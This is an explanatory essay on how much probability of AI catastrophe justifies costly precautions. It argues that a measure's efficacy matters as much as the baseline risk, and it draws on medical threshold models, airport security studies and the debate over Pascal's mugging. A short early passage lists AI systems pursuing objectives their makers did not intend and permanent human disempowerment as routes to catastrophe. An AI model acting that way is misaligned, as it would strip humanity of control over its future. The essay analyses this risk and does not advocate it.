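# Intervention efficacy and the probability of AI catastrophe needed to justify precaution

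## What it takes to justify a precaution against AI catastrophe

A precaution against AI catastrophe is a measure taken now to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) later does irreparable harm to humanity as a whole. Governments could fund AI safety research, license the companies that build the most capable systems, or halt the development of stronger ones for a time. The cost of each is certain, while the harm may never come. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier faces a similar choice. It needs to know how likely a flood is, how much damage the water would do, what the barrier costs, and how much of the water it would stop. Public debate about AI often omits the equivalent of the last quantity, which is how much a precaution would reduce the risk.

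### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, AI catastrophe means an event in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. This definition covers quite different outcomes, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three of them in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Extinction is the disappearance of every living human. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, some people may survive, but they permanently lose the ability to restore a viable human future. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may go on living in comfort.

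An argument for one of these three outcomes does not establish the others. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to adapt or survive. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, if people and institutions handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. The possible causes Sienicki and Sienicki identify are AI systems that act on objectives their makers did not intend, people who deliberately use AI for harm, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes unsafe systems into use. None of these requires a conscious or hostile machine. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assign a probability to any of the three outcomes.

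Researchers who estimate AI risk numerically often define catastrophe differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting events), counts as a catastrophe any five-year period in which more than 10% of the people alive at its start die. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the threshold is about 830 million deaths, an unprecedented disaster that most of humanity would survive.

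*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Its examples of a "catastrophic" outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. The result is worrying, but it has little bearing on extinction because the study's death threshold is about 800 times lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

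### How likely people think it is

The probability that matters for a decision is the baseline risk, the chance of catastrophe over a stated period if nobody takes the measure in question. In conversation people call it "p(doom)", usually without specifying the period or which measures they are assuming.

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, with no end date. In the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential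 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The mean sits well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 round as 1%, 10% and 25%, so the middle half of answers spans a factor of 25. Individual answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The sample is also limited. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, about a tenth replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to.

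A second set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The panel answered under two assumptions about how fast AI improves, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians. If progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the probabilities are 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to kill more than 10% of people, and some expected smaller, earlier accidents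 to lead to protective rules first.

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). (The summary at the top of the article has "this decade" instead, which would leave about four years at most.) Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time frame, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

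The three estimates of around 10% thus refer to different risks. The AI Impacts respondents were estimating the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at any date. The forecasting panel was estimating the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies by 2100, given rapid AI progress. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years above 10%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the panel's 10% is roughly 1.4% a decade, which is roughly an order of magnitude below Hubinger's estimate even though the panel's event is much less extreme.

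Such figures are also hard to use as baseline risks because most surveys do not separate people who expect governments to step in from people who imagine that they do nothing. The first group will give lower numbers. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasts that factor in such restrictions understate the risk a government would run by restricting nothing. Of the figures above, only Williams's is an estimate of the risk without regulation.

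People disagree about whether to act on numbers of this kind. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and little in a forecast of extinction can be tested in advance.

### What a catastrophe would cost

To compare a possible disaster with a certain cost, economists use the expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the loss if it happens. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, so by this standard a precaution that eliminated that risk would be worth buying at any price below $10,000.

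The loss from deaths needs a value in money, and governments already use one, the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life among them is $10 million. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not what a particular person is worth.

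US agencies also use roughly ten million dollars as the value of a statistical life when deciding whether a safety rule or a road improvement justifies its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives values of $9.9 million for 2016 and $10.2 million for 2017. The department adjusts the value for prices and real incomes, and its 2025 figure is $14.2 million, so ten million is now on the low side.

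The stakes for the US population alone follow by multiplication:

330 million people × $10 million = $3.3 quadrillion.

That is $3,300 trillion, about a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. With the 2025 value it would be $4,700 trillion. Using the lower total, the expected loss is $330 trillion at a baseline risk of 10% and $33 trillion at 1%.

However, the loss has to match the event being forecast. The $3.3 quadrillion is the loss if every American dies. An event that barely met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and hit the United States no harder than other countries, would kill a tenth of Americans, for a loss of $330 trillion. At the panel's lowest probability, 0.08% by 2030, the expected loss is about $264 billion. Hubinger's probability, multiplied by the loss if everyone dies, gives more than $330 trillion, over a thousand times as much. Much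 of that gap comes from the difference in probability, and a factor of ten comes from the difference in definition.

The $3.3 quadrillion figure is plainly too low in some respects. It leaves out people outside the United States and people not yet born. It also puts no value on avoiding a future in which people survive but have lost control of it, because the value of a statistical life covers only avoiding death. But the figure extends the method beyond its evidence, since the underlying studies concern small risks to individuals, and nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid the death of a whole nation.

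Lawyers met the same problem earlier, over the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar, had used a value of only $50,000 per life for such a catastrophe, reasoning that the risk was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects that adjustment, because the worth of a life does not depend on how likely the person is to lose it, and multiplies a standard $5 million by the population of the Earth. For six billion people, Posner's value gives a total of $300 trillion and the standard value gives $30 quadrillion. The article then considers future lives, at $129,000 per person per year, which would add about $774 trillion for every further year of human existence. Once those years count, the total depends almost entirely on how many of them one assumes. The US figure avoids that by counting only people now alive, but it leaves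 a great deal out.

### Three precautions

Safety research takes money and skilled people's time. It should give developers ways to find and correct dangerous behaviour before they build systems powerful enough for that behaviour to be disastrous. The economist Charles Jones estimated in 2025 that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk is worthwhile, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year.

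Licensing requires frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems, to satisfy a regulator before they train or release a new system. It is meant to stop unsafe systems while letting the others through, but it creates compliance work and delays for developers, and some useful products reach customers late or never. Governments have so far been more willing to act case by case. On June 12, 2026, for instance, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

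Pausing frontier development temporarily stops work on more capable systems. It should work by giving researchers and institutions time to catch up, but the world loses whatever those systems would have contributed in the meantime, for example to medicine or economic growth. A pause also requires more cooperation than the other precautions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a pause, argues that halting the race would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

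### Why the probability does not settle the matter

Disputes over such measures are usually about how likely disaster is, with support coming from those who think the probability is high. It seems that there must be some threshold above which precaution is justified, and a few economists have calculated one. In its baseline scenario, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, even assuming the technology would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Most of the estimates above are far higher than that.

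The planner in that calculation, though, chooses whether to develop the technology, and not developing it removes the entire risk. Research grants, licences and temporary pauses cannot guarantee that. Each would remove some share of the baseline risk, and that share is the measure's efficacy. An efficacy of 0.1 reduces a 10% risk to 9%.

The break-even probability, the baseline risk at which a measure's benefits equal its cost, has no single value for AI because it falls as the measure's efficacy rises. If a measure would cost the United States $1 trillion and only American lives are counted, someone who puts the baseline risk at 20% but expects the measure to remove a thousandth of it, lowering it to 19.98%, should vote against, because the gain is worth only $660 billion. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 1% but expects the measure to remove a tenth of it should vote in favour, because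 that gain is worth $3.3 trillion. If the measure had no effect, even a 90% risk of catastrophe would not justify spending anything on it.

Surveys seldom ask about efficacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer than most, because the experts also judged a scenario in which governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations. In that scenario, the number of risks with a probability above 10% fell from 18 to 5. This suggests that the experts expect precautions to have some effect, but not how large an effect, because a drop from 11% to 9% changes the count as much as a drop from 11% to zero.

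## The break-even probability and how efficacy enters it

The benefit of a precaution is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the baseline risk and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. A measure with efficacy e removes that share of the risk, so a risk of p × (1 − e) remains and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L. The benefit is the difference:

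p × L − p × (1 − e) × L = p × e × L.

A measure that costs C is worth taking when p × e × L is greater than C. At break-even the two are equal, and dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (e × L).

Dividing by p × L instead gives the required efficacy, the smallest efficacy that justifies the measure for someone who already has a figure for the baseline risk:

e* = C / (p × L).

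If a measure costs $1 trillion and the stakes are $3.3 quadrillion (the value of all American lives at $10 million each), the cost is 1/3,300 of the stakes, or about 0.03%. The break-even probability then depends on efficacy as follows.

| Efficacy of the measure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 303%, so no probability is high enough |

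Each tenfold fall in efficacy raises the threshold tenfold. In the last row, even certain catastrophe would not justify the measure, because preventing a ten-thousandth of a $3.3 quadrillion loss saves only $330 billion. To justify spending $1 trillion, efficacy must be at least 0.03%, the ratio of the cost to the loss.

The second formula gives a required efficacy of about 3% at a baseline risk of 1%, and about 0.3% at a baseline risk of 10%. At a baseline risk of 0.03%, the measure would have to remove the whole risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's lowest forecast implies an expected loss of about $264 billion for the United States, so a $1 trillion measure could not pay for itself even if it removed the whole risk.

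Both formulas are equivalent to requiring that p × e, the absolute risk reduction, be at least C / L. In the example, the measure has to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.03 percentage points. Someone who estimates a 1% risk and 3% efficacy is exactly at break-even, and so is someone who estimates a 30% risk and 0.1% efficacy. They should reach the same conclusion about the measure, even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of 30.

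The cost C is net of side effects, so a pause that delayed useful medicines would have a higher C than its administrative budget. The cost and the risk must also cover the same period. If $1 trillion a year buys protection only for that year, it should be compared with the risk for one year, which is much smaller than the risk for a century. Efficacy e must be positive, because a measure that raises the risk has no break-even probability. Any calculation of how much to spend also needs a value for e. For example, Charles Jones's estimate that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile depends on how much risk he assumes the money removes.

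### How medicine handles efficacy

Doctors face a similar choice when a diagnosis is uncertain and the treatment can do harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease for this choice. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one.

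If no further test is available, a single threshold remains. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its derivation. B is the net benefit of treatment, meaning the difference in outcome between a sick patient who gets the treatment and a sick patient who does not. H is the net harm, the difference in outcome between a healthy patient whom the doctor leaves alone and a healthy patient who gets the treatment anyway. Treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. The doctor is indifferent when p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the threshold:

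1 / (1 + B/H).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. If it is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%.

Efficacy does not appear as a separate term because it is part of B. A drug that does nothing for the disease leaves a sick patient no better off, so B is zero at best and the threshold is 100%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a version that makes the dependence visible. With benefits and harms weighted equally, it is

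harm of treatment / (relative risk reduction × M),

where M is the risk of death or serious illness that the disease carries without treatment. The relative risk reduction is the share of that risk the treatment removes, which is what efficacy means for AI measures.

The two versions agree. If everyone who takes the drug bears its harm, H, then the net benefit to a sick patient, B, is relative risk reduction × M − H, so B + H equals relative risk reduction × M. Since 1 / (1 + B/H) equals H / (B + H), the first formula becomes H / (relative risk reduction × M), which is the second. It has the same form as C / (e × L), with the harm of treatment as the cost and M as the stakes.

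Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and the drug for it kills 1% of those who take it. If the drug halves deaths from the disease, it breaks even when the probability that the patient has the disease is 1% / (0.5 × 20%), or 10%. If it prevents only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold is 50%. If it prevents a twentieth, the threshold is 100%, so even a patient who certainly has the disease gains nothing on average. Two doctors who agree on the probability of disease can therefore disagree about prescribing the drug, because they disagree about how well it works.

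Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, reached a similar formula from the number needed to treat, the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad event. They looked for the threshold number, at which the harm of treating that many patients equals the benefit of preventing one event. To find it, they multiplied the rate of each side effect by its badness relative to the event, added up the results and took the reciprocal. The minimum event rate, the lowest risk without treatment that justifies treating, is then

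1 / (threshold number needed to treat × relative risk reduction).

For example, if a drug against strokes causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is half as bad as a stroke, the harm per patient is 1% of a stroke and the threshold number is 100. If the drug prevents 25% of strokes, it is worth giving to patients whose risk of stroke is above 4%. If it prevents 5%, the minimum risk rises to 20%. In the $1 trillion example, the cost is 1/3,300 of the stakes, so the threshold number is 3,300. At an efficacy of 1%, the minimum event rate is 1 / (3,300 × 0.01), the same 3% as in the table.

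Even in medicine, thresholds can be set without reference to efficacy. Patients who have had a blood clot in a deep vein or a lung may take anticoagulants to prevent another, though the drugs raise the risk of bleeding. Many guidelines class a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how these cut-offs had been calculated. Their own threshold for such cases is the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction.

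All these formulas assume that a treatment removes about the same share of the risk whether the risk is high or low. Djulbegovic and colleagues take that to be true of most medical interventions. The assumption is much less safe for AI, because whatever makes the baseline risk high may also make it hard to reduce. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the baseline risk is 1% and a research programme would remove 20% of it. If it is hard, the baseline risk is 19% and the programme would remove 1% of it. In both cases the risk falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the two risks (10%) and the two efficacies (10.5%) separately and then multiplying them gives a fall of about one percentage point, which is more than five times too much, so the expected fall has to be calculated by averaging the product p × e across the two cases.

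### Body scanners and cockpit barriers

Doctors can estimate the relative risk reduction from trials. A government considering an AI precaution is more like a security agency, which cannot run a controlled trial on terrorists.

Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, studied the scanners that the US Transportation Security Administration was installing at airports, at a cost of about $1.2 billion a year by 2014. Their main purpose was to stop suicide bombers from carrying explosives onto airliners. Stewart and Mueller multiplied the probability of an attack by the losses and the risk reduction, subtracted the cost, and solved for the attack probability at which the net benefit is zero.

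They assumed losses of $2 billion to $50 billion. The lower figure is roughly the value of 300 lives at $6.5 million each. The upper figure is rounded up from a low-end estimate of what the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost the American economy, 0.3% of GDP.

Stewart and Mueller had to estimate the risk reduction from assumptions. They supposed that a bomber has a 90% chance of getting past each of ten existing layers of security before boarding, then a 50% chance of avoiding interference from passengers and crew. The bomb has a 75% chance of detonating, and a detonation has a 75% chance of bringing the plane down. Multiplying these gives the bomber a 9.8% chance of success. They then gave the scanners three 50% chances to defeat the plot: by stopping the bomber from boarding, by forcing the use of a less reliable detonator, and by keeping the bomb too small. That cuts the chance of success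 to 1.2%, a fall of 8.6 percentage points. To allow for uncertainty, they used a range of 5 to 10% for the risk reduction.

At the averages of $26 billion and 7.5%, the break-even attack probability is

$1.2 billion / ($26 billion × 0.075) = 61.5% a year,

or more than one attack every two years, all of them starting from US airports. A decision-maker who wanted to be 90% sure that the scanners were worth the money would need 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year. More generous assumptions lowered the threshold but left it high. With a risk reduction of 5 to 20%, the break-even probability was still 39 to 53% a year.

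The risk reduction in these results is a fall in percentage points, which is easy to misread. The scanners remove about 88% of the risk that existing security leaves (from 9.8% to 1.2%), and that share is their efficacy, e. Multiplying by 7.5% works only if the attack probability counts every attempt, including the nine in ten that would fail without the scanners. Stewart and Mueller call these attacks "otherwise successful", which fits their arithmetic only if it means attacks that would succeed if there were no other obstacles. The equivalent threshold for attacks that would defeat existing security is 9.8% of 61.5%, about 6% a year, or one every 17 years. People who think one such attack every two years is absurdly frequent might find one every 17 years plausible.

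Claims about AI policy have the same ambiguity. If an expert says that licensing would cut a 10% risk "by 5%", the remaining risk could be 5% or 9.5%. At stakes of $3.3 quadrillion, licensing is worth $165 trillion under the first reading and $16.5 trillion under the second.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, compared three defences against hijackers who want to crash a plane into a target. A lightweight barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for the American fleet. It breaks even if the annual probability of an otherwise successful attack is above 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. Arming pilots breaks even at 2%. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, break even only above two attacks a year. That threshold is over 400 times the one for barriers, but marshals cost only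 about 90 times as much. The loss from a hijacking is the same in both cases, so the rest of the gap comes from the barriers' greater efficacy. They remove more than four times as much of the risk.

In the same paper, Stewart and Mueller point out that an analyst who is confident about the threat can solve instead for the minimum risk reduction a measure needs to break even. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, did this for a proposed rule on the documents travellers must show at American land borders. They took an estimate of the annual loss from terrorism, which corresponds to p × L, from a commercial risk model and calculated the "critical risk reduction", which corresponds to e*. The result depends on the accuracy of the risk model, but it gives officials a specific claim about the rule to examine.

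### Break-even analysis in US regulation

American agencies use break-even analysis when they cannot put a value on a rule's benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends the practice in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). As he describes it, the agency asks how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule.

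For several of the rules he lists, the break-even result is a required efficacy. A rule on loading and unloading tank trucks that carry hazardous materials, costing $3.5 million a year, would break even if it prevented 40% of the relevant incidents. A training rule for railway workers would break even by preventing 7% of accidents with human causes. National standards against sexual abuse in prisons, costing about $470 million a year, would break even by reducing the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total.

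The agencies then had to judge whether their rules would do that well. The tank truck regulator thought 40% was reasonable based on the available literature and expert judgement, since it had counted only incidents involving largely preventable human error. Sunstein thinks the Department of Justice should have explained why it expected its prison rule to prevent at least 1,671 cases. *Assessing Risk Effectiveness and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, a review of American transport safety rules, found that analysts often rely on expert judgement or a qualitative discussion to connect a rule to its intended outcome.

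Other agencies combine probability and efficacy in a single figure. The Department of Homeland Security proposed restrictions on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can serve as an explosive, at about $95.5 million a year. It put the cost of the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City at $1.35 billion and concluded that the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. The rule would therefore have to stop every attack if they would otherwise happen every 14.1 years, but only a tenth of them if they would happen every 1.4 years. If they would happen once in 50 years, preventing them could not justify the rule's cost. An official who reads only "one attack every 14.1 years" may judge whether an attack is likely and forget to ask whether the rule would stop it. In *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (2009), Farrow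 and Shapiro complained more broadly that the department's break-even analysis contained key assumptions it had not made explicit.

### When the calculation settles a decision

Sunstein argues that break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, the agency should go ahead, and if the highest plausible benefit falls short, it should not. The same test works for efficacy. Suppose everyone in a dispute over a $1 trillion AI measure accepts a baseline risk of at least 1% and an efficacy of at least 5%. The required efficacy at a 1% risk is about 3%, so they should all support the measure, even without settling whether the risk is 1% or 50%. If they all think the measure would remove less than 0.03% of the risk, they should all reject it.

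The plausible range for a rule's effect on risk often includes the break-even point. Sunstein's example is a financial rule that costs between $300 million and $5 billion and is meant to prevent a meltdown that would cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. At the highest cost and the smallest loss, the rule must reduce the probability of a meltdown by one in thirty, or 3.3 percentage points, to break even, which Sunstein describes as "both high and speculative" for a single rule. At the lowest cost and the largest loss, it needs a reduction of only about one in 170,000. If the regulator does not know where the rule's actual effect falls between these two figures, the calculation does not settle whether the rule is worth adopting.

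The same thing happens with AI when someone offers a 10% baseline risk as sufficient reason for a $1 trillion measure. Under the formula, that amounts to claiming that the measure removes at least 0.3% of the risk. If nobody can say whether it would, the argument rests on a guess about efficacy instead of a guess about probability. Sunstein concedes that without bounds or helpful comparisons, a break-even analysis may be little more than a hunch. He still values it because it identifies the missing information and states an assumption that others can dispute and later test.

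The legal scholar Daniel Farber doubts that bounds are as easy to find as this suggests. In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), he points out that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, and that the same uncertainty may make their upper and lower limits unreliable. He especially worries about unlikely but disastrous outcomes, which officials tend to leave out of the range. His examples include the failures to foresee that terrorists might use airliners as weapons and that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Groupthink, optimism and a long run of years in which nothing went wrong can all narrow the range.

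Farber also warns against acting only when the harm will more likely than not exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh all the other possibilities. The same reasoning applies to uncertain efficacy. Suppose a $1 trillion research programme has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of removing 5% of the risk. At a baseline risk of 10%, it needs an efficacy of 0.3% to break even, and it will probably fall short. But its average efficacy is 0.5%, so its expected benefit is $1.65 trillion and it is worth funding. A decision-maker who insisted on being 90% sure of a net gain, the stricter standard in the body-scanner study, would reject it.

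Farber's suggested alternatives include careful surveys of outside experts, which could counter groupthink within an agency, and decision rules that take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. These would make officials consider extreme outcomes, but someone would still have to use judgement to choose the experts or the weights and, for AI, to estimate how far the measure would change the worst case.

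Farber also objects that break-even analysis encourages officials to consider only two options, adopting the proposal or doing nothing. This is a problem even when a measure passes easily. When the prison standards passed comfortably, several commentators urged the Department of Justice to make them stricter, but it declined on grounds Farber considers dubious. A $1 trillion AI measure with an efficacy of 10% would also pass easily at a baseline risk of 1%, with an expected benefit of $3.3 trillion. But a $100 billion version that removed 9% of the risk would bring $2.97 trillion. The smaller version is the better choice, since the remaining $900 billion would buy only $330 billion of extra benefit.

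## Confusing the probability of catastrophe with the probability of averting it

A high baseline risk is a reason to adopt a measure only if the measure would lower that risk. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a short essay, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, about a common exchange that overlooks this. A sceptic compares working on AI safety to falling for a "Pascal's mugging", and a defender replies that the comparison fails because p(doom) is high. Thornley thinks both are wrong.

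### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about expected value. In the original version, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he does not get it. He is almost certainly lying. But if there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, and he threatens a quadrillion people, then paying him five dollars saves a thousand lives on average. Whatever probability the victim assigns to the threat, the mugger can name enough deaths to make paying look worthwhile. Most people find it absurd to pay, though they disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

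Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The mugging doesn't need infinite rewards. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a more everyday version, in which a mugger in a quiet pub wants a pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

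### Thornley's argument

Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a 50% probability.

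That reply should not persuade anyone to hand over a wallet. Thornley's argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A Pascal's mugging depends on a tiny probability that your action makes the difference.
2. That probability can be tiny even when the baseline risk is high, as it is in the story.
3. So a high p(doom) does not show that working on AI safety is not a mugging. Its defenders have to argue that the chance of averting doom is high enough.

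The probability of making a difference is the absolute risk reduction, p × e. In the story p is 50% and e is one in a bajillion, so paying lowers the chance of hell by one in two bajillion. (Half the time the coin would have landed heads anyway.)

The expected-value formula still favours paying the mugger, since a one in two bajillion chance of saving ten bajillion people from hell saves five people in expectation, for one wallet. Break-even analysis has the same problem when the stakes are astronomical. If only American lives count, valued at $3.3 quadrillion in total, how serious the problem is depends on who is deciding. A $1 trillion government measure has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 3,300, which is far larger than the mugger's odds. A $100,000 donation has to lower it by only about 1 in 33 billion, so the donor has more reason than the government to worry about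 this problem.

Thornley also claims that one person's chance of averting doom is "high, or at least high enough". He thinks the outcome is still open, and that his readers can influence presidents and the heads of AI companies through a chain of at most about four acquaintances. The only figure he offers is that the chance is well above one in a bajillion, which even a tiny chance would satisfy. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 10 chance of influencing the next, the chance of reaching the end is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is 1 in 100 million. A determined campaigner can improve these odds by trying many chains, but the person at the end must still be able to change the outcome.

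People who agree on a probability may still disagree about whether acting on it is Pascalian. In a separate online discussion, one participant guessed that a person working on AI safety lowers the risk by about 50 in a million, or less, and said that devoting a career to so small a reduction was Pascalian. Another replied that nobody would call a lottery Pascalian if it had a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning and a positive expected return. The first participant was concerned with how much of a life the gamble would take up, and he did not consider voting Pascalian because it requires so little commitment.

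### One person's chance and everyone's

Several readers thought Thornley had misread the exchange. One pointed out that people usually cite p(doom) when arguing about what society should do, against a sceptic who accepts that strong action would reduce the risk and doubts only that the risk is large. A high p(doom) fully answers that sceptic. Thornley accepted this for governments. He thinks the assumption that the world could avert a likely catastrophe is safe enough to leave unstated, but that the same assumption about a single person is far too doubtful.

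Governments may be able to avert a catastrophe even if the particular bill before them would do little to help. If a worldwide halt would remove 90% of the risk and a reporting rule would remove 0.1%, someone voting on the reporting rule needs the 0.1% figure.

Another reader argued that tiny chances stop being suspicious when they add up. If ten thousand people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each contributes one in a million on average. They would all want the group to act, and it would be strange if every member declined because one in a million is too small. Kosonen (2023) makes a similar case in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, using an asteroid heading for Earth. Each of many available defences costs little and has a very low probability of working. Someone who ignores very low probabilities would launch none of them, even if launching them all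 would almost certainly save the planet.

Kosonen's own estimate for AI separates baseline risk from efficacy. According to a summary of the paper, she assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century and supposes that $1 billion of safety spending would remove 1% of it. The absolute reduction is 1 in 100,000, which she considers conservative. Counting only American lives, it is worth $33 billion. Whether the reduction is too small to count depends on the threshold. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day. That would exclude this reduction, but it would count under the mathematician Condorcet's cut-off of 1 in 144,768.

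A commenter on the summary objected to using the group's probability, because a donor controls only her own donation and it is unclear why she should base her choice on what would happen if everybody gave. The objection seems right for a donor who cannot influence the others, but it is weaker for a government, which can pay for the whole programme.

### Small chances that people already take seriously

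Readers also asked Thornley whether voting, or looking for a cancer breakthrough, counts as a Pascal's mugging. One reader replied that votes help sustain democracy even when they do not change a result, and that cancer research produces several meaningful breakthroughs a year, so a researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of making one. Neither case is exactly like AI safety, which has no record of success comparable to that of cancer research.

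Lewis (2022) suggests in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that probabilities of one in a million or more shouldn't raise concerns about Pascal's mugging. His examples come largely from safety work. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Nobody thinks the pilots have been tricked into doing this, even though a single briefing lowers the risk of a crash by far less than one in a million.

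Lewis concedes that the figure depends on how one divides up the activity. He roughly estimates that failing to look before crossing a road adds about 8 in a million to the chance of injury each time. Over a lifetime of crossings, the added risk is thousands of times larger. Similarly, the effect of a safety programme can seem negligible if one considers a single grant and substantial if one considers the whole budget.

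Pilots and road users also have statistics on the risks they face. One reader proposed in a comment on Lewis's essay that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks solid evidence and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* similarly argues that evidence is often too coarse to fix the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that there is sometimes good reason to round it down to zero. Someone who puts a safety grant's effect at one in ten million probably cannot distinguish that figure from zero, or from a small chance of making matters worse. Thornley agreed with a reader that people entering AI safety should count the chance of causing doom along with the chance of averting it.

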